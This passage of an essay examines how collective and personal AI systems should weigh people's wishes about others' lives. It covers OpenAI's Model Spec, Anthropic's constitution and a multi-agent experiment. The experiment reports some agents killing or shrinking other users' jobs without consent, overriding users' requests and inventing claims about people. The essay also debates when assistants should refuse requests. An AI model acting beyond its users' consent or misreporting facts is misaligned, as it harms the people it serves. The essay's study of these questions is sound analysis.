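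Cederborg agrees that people probably won't pursue the parliament with a lottery now that they know about its flaw, but disagrees that an AI that follows instructions removes the danger. Arbital recommends building a more limited AI first and attempting CEV later. A coalition of governments might use an obedient AI to stop rival projects, then hurriedly choose a permanent goal because one member expected to lose power at home. The commenter on the 2025 post accepted most of this, but thought a pause in AI development was too unlikely to plan for. The objection makes the problem less urgent but doesn't show that any of the rules is safe.

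Bill might also change his mind. The commenter who doubted that suffering must outweigh joy suspects that nobody would still favour eternal torture after enough reflection, and that true fanatics are too rare to matter. But even a rare fanatic could do harm in the parliament. If Bill is one of a million people, he has a one-in-a-million chance of winning the lottery. If his plan is worth −1 billion to each of the others, that chance lowers the expected value for each of them by 1,000.

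Reflection is more promising, because it should weaken hatred that rests on false beliefs or that people are ashamed of, as Fred would be. It may have less effect on a conviction that someone endorses wholeheartedly and has built their life around. Nobody has extrapolated a human mind, so there is no evidence about how many such convictions would survive. Majority rule goes wrong only if hostility remains common, but the lottery could go wrong if even one person remained hostile. Even with no fanatics left, the others might agree to change Dave.

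### Beings without a delegate

Arbital would give a delegate to every living human, including young children and people who have never heard of AI. The dead would get none unless the living chose to include them. Animals would get none either, partly because their extrapolated wishes might be bizarre or cruel, and partly because people who do not care about animals might fight over the AI if pigs had a share of the power. Yudkowsky expects that if people ought to protect pigs, their extrapolated wishes will include doing so.

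Pigs would therefore depend entirely on human external preferences, and Cederborg's remedy could leave them worse off. Ruth's wish that Daniel close his shed is about him as well as the pigs. If he has real influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts, he may be able to block hers, while the pigs have no such influence over his wish to keep and eat them. In the original parliament, people like Ruth could at least have used their influence on the pigs' behalf.

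Ruth's son would have a delegate, who could object to both his mother's and Daniel's plans for him. A baby is a harder case. Yudkowsky feared that an AI that extrapolated only what was in a baby's mind would produce something very strange, because the expectation that babies will become human adults comes from their parents and their genes. If the baby's delegate could reject other people's wishes about it, the AI might have to ignore the parents' wish for an ordinary childhood, unless that wish counted as concern for the baby's well-being.

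Digital minds that count morally could also have delegates. Under majority rule, someone could copy such a mind to gain votes. Copying would achieve much less under Cederborg's remedy, because each copy would have a special say only over wishes about itself. But the remedy would not protect a mind whose designer had built it to approve of being mistreated.

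## AI assistants asked to influence other people's lives

Nobody has built a collective AI. The AI people use today mostly works for one person at a time, and that person may have wishes about how somebody else lives. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to find out who buys Daniel's pork and write to them. Daniel gives the assistant no instructions, so its developer has to decide in advance how much weight it should give to the effects on him.

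### Serving the user or everyone affected

*Aligned with Whom?*, by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effect on other people. It is socially aligned if it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a developer called Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. It succeeds but also makes politics much more polarised, and Mark leaves it running, so the system is aligned with him but not with society.

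An assistant with only direct alignment would do to Daniel whatever Ruth wanted. Korinek and Balwit think nobody can achieve ideal social alignment in practice, and look to social norms, laws, markets and technical design for a more limited version. An assistant that attempted the ideal would also have to decide whether to count Ruth's distress about the shed among the effects it weighs, and Dworkin and Hart never agreed about that.

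In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, look for a middle position. They call an assistant misaligned if it favours one of four parties (the assistant itself, its user, its developer or society) too much at another's expense. They also discuss limiting assistants by Mill's harm principle, under which an assistant would help users live as they like unless this harmed someone else.

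Mill meant his principle for laws and public pressure, and a refusal to help is much milder than either. If an assistant declines to write Ruth's letters, she can write them herself. An AI company could therefore refuse some requests that a government ought to permit. But refusals become less mild as people depend more on a few assistants for their letters, shopping and legal advice, because a refusal by all of them would work much like a ban.

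*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects the idea that an assistant should add up everyone's preferences, because doing so takes too much computation, rewards people for misreporting what they want, and suits a single powerful system better than the many systems people use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each system to follow standards that fit its social role and that everyone with a stake in that role has negotiated and agreed on. A human letting agent, for example, works for the landlord but still owes applicants honest answers.

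Role-based norms explain why the same words can be acceptable from one system and not from another. An AI campaign consultant may write a one-sided leaflet against pig farming, but an AI tutor teaching Ruth's son about farming should not give it to him as a lesson. The proposal gives less guidance when a role is new. Doctors and lawyers have had centuries to work out what they owe to people other than their clients, but an assistant that serves a mother and her teenage son on the same account has no such tradition. Another limitation is that the pigs cannot take part in negotiating the role.

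### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

These academic proposals date from 2022 and 2024. AI companies now publish rules of their own, and they have borrowed something from each approach.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which is close to direct alignment. The others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms, so it involves both social alignment and roles.

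When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which take priority. OpenAI's firmest rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Some limits apply to everyone: the previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ruled out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or "targeted or scaled exclusion". According to thezvi's line-by-line comparison of the two versions, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, these red lines are unchanged in the new one.

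One change that matters to people like Daniel is that users can now explicitly override the instruction to control side effects, which nobody could override before. Thezvi regrets this, but reports that, according to a Claude model, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. Still, this protection is weak if Ruth can switch it off, so Daniel has to rely mainly on the firm limits on serious harm.

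Examples in the Model Spec show how far a model should go in serving its user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user asks for help inviting friends to a birthday party for Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. The model should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety. In another, a user wants the model to use any means possible to get a $150 fee waived by an airline that makes exceptions only for the bereaved. The model must not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

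OpenAI also doesn't want its models to lecture. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write one that mentions the heavy regulation, and it would break the rules by first demanding an ethical justification. Tobacco kills a great many people, but the business is lawful and its adult customers choose to smoke. The model should also give both sides' arguments about a court decision, even to a user who has called themselves a committed Democrat, unless the user asks for a partisan account.

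Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It relies more on judgment and less on ranked rules than OpenAI's document does, and thezvi thinks OpenAI's revision has widened that difference. Under the constitution, Claude should follow reasonable instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it and users, and treat everyone else decently. If Claude negotiated with Daniel on Ruth's behalf, it should take her side without lying to him. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Writing a persuasive essay at a user's request does not count as lying, because everyone understands the essay argues one side.

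Under its constitution, when a request might do harm, Claude should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether they have consented. It should also weigh privacy and the welfare of non-human beings that matter morally, among other values. On contested questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its political opinions to itself. Anthropic also wants it to act, where it can, in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept. This resembles Rawls's approach and has the same weakness, because Ruth and Daniel disagree about which beings are owed justice.

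These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Whether an assistant should volunteer to do good

These rules mostly cover what an assistant should refuse. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, both of Forethought, argued in March 2026 that AI should sometimes also be proactively prosocial, meaning it should look for ways to benefit other people without being asked. For example, someone who asks for help planning a garden party may not have thought about the baby next door. The assistant could suggest ending the music at nine, as a considerate human planner probably would.

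Small suggestions add up when one model talks to so many people. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users and makes one such suggestion to each of them every week. If each suggestion causes the user one cent's worth of trouble and saves somebody else ten cents' worth, the 5.2 billion suggestions made in a year would have a net benefit of $468 million. But if one suggestion in ten expresses the developer's view of how people should live, the company would also be pushing people in the same direction 520 million times a year, and few users would notice.

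The main objection is the scale of the influence. Someone with strong views about meat influences a few neighbours, but a company that trains those views into its model influences everyone who uses it in the kitchen. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own aim and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that if its models used the company's view of what is good for society to choose which instructions to obey, the company would be judging morality at a very broad level. Under Anthropic's constitution, there are also limits on how far Claude should go to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to address, though Claude should take special care not to cause harm itself.

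The objection is strongest against suggestions that serve moralistic or paternalistic preferences. Telling the party host about the baby serves an altruistic preference, since it helps the neighbours get what they themselves want. An assistant can openly make many such suggestions, which the user is free to ignore, without taking a position on how anyone should live. But if Daniel's assistant orders pig feed for him every week, it takes a position whether or not it mentions how pigs live in closed sheds. It treats the pigs as part of his private life if it says nothing, and as neighbours if it mentions their conditions.

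Users may also need protection from AI that steers them for their own good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses AI and liberty in *Liberal AI*. His earlier article, *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), describes AI systems that help people choose products when they lack information or make predictable mistakes, such as paying too little attention to future costs. Sunstein wanted people to keep a high degree of freedom because they care about different things, and he warned that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit those mistakes.

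Robert Sugden, one of the economists who defined rights as permissions, has long criticised Sunstein's work on nudges, which steer choices without forbidding any. Sunstein wants to help people make choices that are better by their own standards. Sugden doubts that people who make mistakes always have a settled preference that a helper could discover. If they don't, the helper is supplying the preference. An AI assistant that knows a user's history could supply preferences far more effectively than a simple nudge such as a sign in a canteen.

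The revised Model Spec deals with the danger by separating advice from decisions. A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually want as "a decision the user has already made". If a user has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake, the model asks once for confirmation and orders the cake if the user gives it. Thezvi would let people bind themselves more tightly. Either rule leaves the user in charge, but it is harder to give the user's sister or tenant the same control over their own lives, because they are not in the conversation.

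### One assistant each, or one for everyone

Giving each person a separate assistant works less well when the assistants have to share something. It looked like a way round Sen's theorem because each assistant could supply its own user's novels. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested the case where something must be shared, using five AI models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. In each scenario, several users wanted different things from one limited resource. Either a single agent, called a coordinator, served all the users, or each user had their own agent. The separate agents could exchange messages in one version but not in another. They ran most scenarios 20 times for each arrangement.

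The results below are for two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with separate agents that could exchange messages:

| What the users share | What counts as success | Separate agents: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Coordinator: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, against the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Four programmers share the machines that test code before a deadline | Value of merged code, against the best feasible plan | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
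| Patients share a fully booked clinic's calendar | The urgent patient gets in on time and the displaced patient gets a new slot | 71%, 65% | 84%, 74% |
| 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking | The result honours one person's special request | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the separate agents' rate |

When the separate agents could not send messages, they did far worse in the computing setting, at 7% and 2%, and rarely honoured the special request in the group orders. But at the clinic they mostly did as well as agents that could send messages, and sometimes better, because they could still read shared notes about each patient.

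Some failures occurred because no agent took charge. As computing teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Other agents took charge too readily. GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so judging by total score alone would usually favor interference.

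The group orders come closest to external preferences. In some of them, one person asked to pay more than an even share so that the others could pay less, which is an altruistic wish about other people. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode the special request, for example by removing an item someone had asked for or adding one they had declined. More than half of the Claude runs contained invented claims about a person. (Opus 5 identified these claims, including those in its own runs, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against those of humans.)

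Better rules closed much of the gap. At the clinic, the researchers told every agent not to put off urgent patients, to act on what relatives told it about a patient, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above either model's coordinator. For group orders, the researchers reran failed cases. With no other change, Opus 5 honoured the request in 46% of reruns and Sonnet 5 in 30%. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages raised these rates to 73% and 62%. The clinic result is encouraging for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because a shared standard for the job helped while the agents still served separate people.

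The coordinator's advantage would be harder to reproduce in Ruth and Daniel's town. The researchers could score the computing jobs because they had given each one a value, but nobody can give Ruth's wish about the shed a value without taking a side. A coordinator that served both of them would be a small collective AI with the same difficulties as the large one. The experiment is better evidence about shared calendars and budgets, where people mostly accept that an urgent case should come first.

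### Three tests for a request

Neither company's document has a rule for every wish about other people's lives, but three tests can help sort the requests that the rules don't cover.

Means are how the assistant would change what someone does. Information and honest persuasion leave the decision with that person. Payment usually does too, unless the person is too desperate to refuse. Deception and coercion take the decision away. Standing covers whether the being affected has claims of its own, whether it has agreed or can object, and whether the user has any rightful authority over it. Scale is the number of beings affected if everyone likely to make the same request had it granted, because a developer is choosing one policy for all of them.

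### Reading a 16-year-old's messages

A father asks his assistant to log into his 16-year-old daughter's account every night and summarise her messages. He has some authority over her, and he would be to blame if he ignored a real danger. But she is close to the age when that authority ends. The assistant would also be reading messages from her friends, over whom he has no authority.

If the family has agreed that he may look, and she knows this, he is supervising her. If he secretly uses a password he found in her room, he is deceiving her, and she may stop confiding in anyone once she finds out.

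Teenagers in general could lose their privacy because of a few worried parents, even though the effect looks small in one home. If 2% of parents had an AI read their teenager's messages, and each teenager exchanged messages with 50 others, chosen independently, about 64% of teenagers would be writing to at least one friend whose messages an AI was reading.

The assistant should help the father raise the subject with his daughter and set up controls she can see. It should decline to read everything in secret. If he has a specific reason for alarm, such as an unknown adult asking her to meet, a narrow search for that person's messages is much easier to defend, though he should probably tell her afterwards.

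### Persuading a sister to leave her religion

A woman thinks her adult sister's church is making her sister miserable, and asks an AI assistant to help persuade her to leave. The assistant may help with honest persuasion, and Mill wanted people to try harder to persuade one another. The sister can argue, change the subject or hang up, so refusing to help would only spare her a conversation.

The request changes if the woman pastes in ten years of private letters and asks which of her sister's griefs would be most useful, because that plan works by bypassing her sister's judgment. Anthropic's constitution treats any influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. The woman could apply this test to herself by asking whether she would let her sister read the prompt. Offering to pay the sister's rent if she leaves is more honest, but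 the sister would find the offer hard to refuse if she were about to lose her home.

At scale, the worry is that the model may be better at helping one side than the other. Suppose a million people ask for this kind of help, half of them wanting a relative to leave a religion and half wanting one to stay. If the model's help works 5% of the time for both groups, 25,000 people leave and 25,000 stay. If it works 6% of the time for leaving and 4% for staying, 30,000 leave and 20,000 stay. This difference wouldn't be visible in any single conversation, so developers would have to test for it by asking the model for the same help on behalf of each side.

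### Banning a neighbour's lawful practice

Ruth asks her assistant to help her get the town to ban pig sheds. She wants to use persuasion to bring about coercion, since a ban would force Daniel to stop. An assistant that refused to help anyone restrict a lawful practice would be favouring whatever the law already permits. It would have refused to help the campaigners who got child labour banned in England.

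Daniel has a fair chance to defend himself because he can speak at the meeting, vote against the ban and ask his own assistant for help. The town's procedure is therefore the right place to look for abuses. A letter in Ruth's name is ordinary politics, but five thousand letters in the names of invented residents would deceive the council about what the town wants, and OpenAI's red lines rule out eroding "participation in civic processes". The assistant should draft her speech, find evidence about how pigs fare in closed sheds, tell her if the evidence is weaker than she hopes, and give Daniel equally good help if he asks.

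An assistant that helps both sides equally is still not neutral about the pigs, because it treats the dispute as one that voters may settle either way. Most people would not want it to be as even-handed about a campaign to legalise slavery.

### Choosing tenants by how they live

A landlady wants tenants who share her values, and asks an AI assistant to search applicants' social media for signs of religion, drinking and unmarried partners. She will reject some applicants, who will never learn why, but she won't deceive anyone or force anyone to do anything.

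The law settles part of this. The US Fair Housing Act bars most landlords from choosing tenants by religion, among other things, but exempts some owners who live in the small buildings they rent out. Leaving religion off the application form is not enough to comply. In another example from *Aligned with Whom?*, a developer removes race from the data for a program that screens job applicants, and the program learns to use names, addresses and colleges instead. A program told to look for quiet, traditional households could likewise use such details to pick out churchgoers.

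Scale makes the largest difference to what an assistant should do. If five landlords each reject 30% of applicants for unrelated reasons, only about one applicant in 400 is rejected by all five. If they all use the same model with the same idea of a good tenant, all five reject the same 30%. A person letting the spare room in her own home can reasonably care whether the lodger drinks, and an assistant could help her write a candid advertisement so that applicants can decide whether the room suits them. A company with 10,000 flats has no such interest, and its choices could leave people with nowhere to live. For the company, the assistant should check applicants only for things like references and ability to pay, and should refuse to search anyone's private life.

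This would not prevent people from founding a religious village with its own houses, as Nozick would allow, because they would be openly asking newcomers to join, and the newcomers could live elsewhere.

### Simulated people who are made to suffer

Suppose a man asks his assistant to create 1,000 simulated people with memories, families and fears, and to keep them in terror for his amusement. Whether he wrongs anyone depends on whether the simulated people can feel, which nobody can yet test with any confidence. If they can, he is coercing them completely. The assistant therefore needs some view about their moral status to judge how coercive the request is and how many people it affects.

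The assistant can refuse without settling whether the characters would suffer. The man would lose an evening's entertainment, whereas agreeing might mean that 1,000 people are tortured. That comparison doesn't justify refusing every request that mentions pain. A novelist who wants a harrowing scene needs only text, and a hospital planner who models a queue of patients needs only a few numbers for each. The man's request is different because he wants lasting characters that respond to cruelty as people would, and he wants them only so that he can be cruel to them.

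A refusal may not stop him, since he could run another developer's model at home, but the assistant would at least not be building the place for him.

### Where the tests disagree

| Request | Means | Standing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the daughter's messages | Against, if secret | Partly for the father, against as regards her friends | Against, if many parents do it |
| Persuade the sister | For, if honest | For, since she is an adult who can refuse | For, unless the model argues one side better |
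| Ban the pig shed | For the campaign, though it aims at coercion | Depends on the pigs, and Daniel can answer back | Large, but open to everyone in the town |
| Screen the tenants | No lies or force, but secret searching | Applicants have not agreed | For a spare room, against for 10,000 flats |
| Run the suffering people | Against, if they can feel | Unknown | Against, since copies are cheap |

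All three give much the same answer only in the sister's case, as long as the woman is honest. The father's authority partly supports what he wants, but the means count against it. Since open supervision would also protect his daughter, which is the reason his authority gives him, the means should decide his case.

The number of people affected is a poor test on its own. A successful campaign against pig sheds would affect more people than one father's snooping, but it is easier to defend because those people can take part in the decision. The number matters most when the influence was already doubtful, or when affecting so many people removes their alternatives, as it does for the tenants.

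The sharpest conflict is between means and standing. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to write a false job application so that she can get into a large pig farm and film it. If the pigs count morally, the deception might expose serious cruelty, and some respected journalists have lied to get into places for similar reasons. A person who knew the farm might decide that the lie was justified. But an assistant usually has only Ruth's account to go on, and whatever it does for her it will also do for other people who are just as sure that they are rescuing someone, such as Daniel, who could ask for a false letter to get Ruth's son into a church school. This is a good reason for an assistant to be stricter about deception than a conscientious person would be, even though the pigs may suffer as a result.
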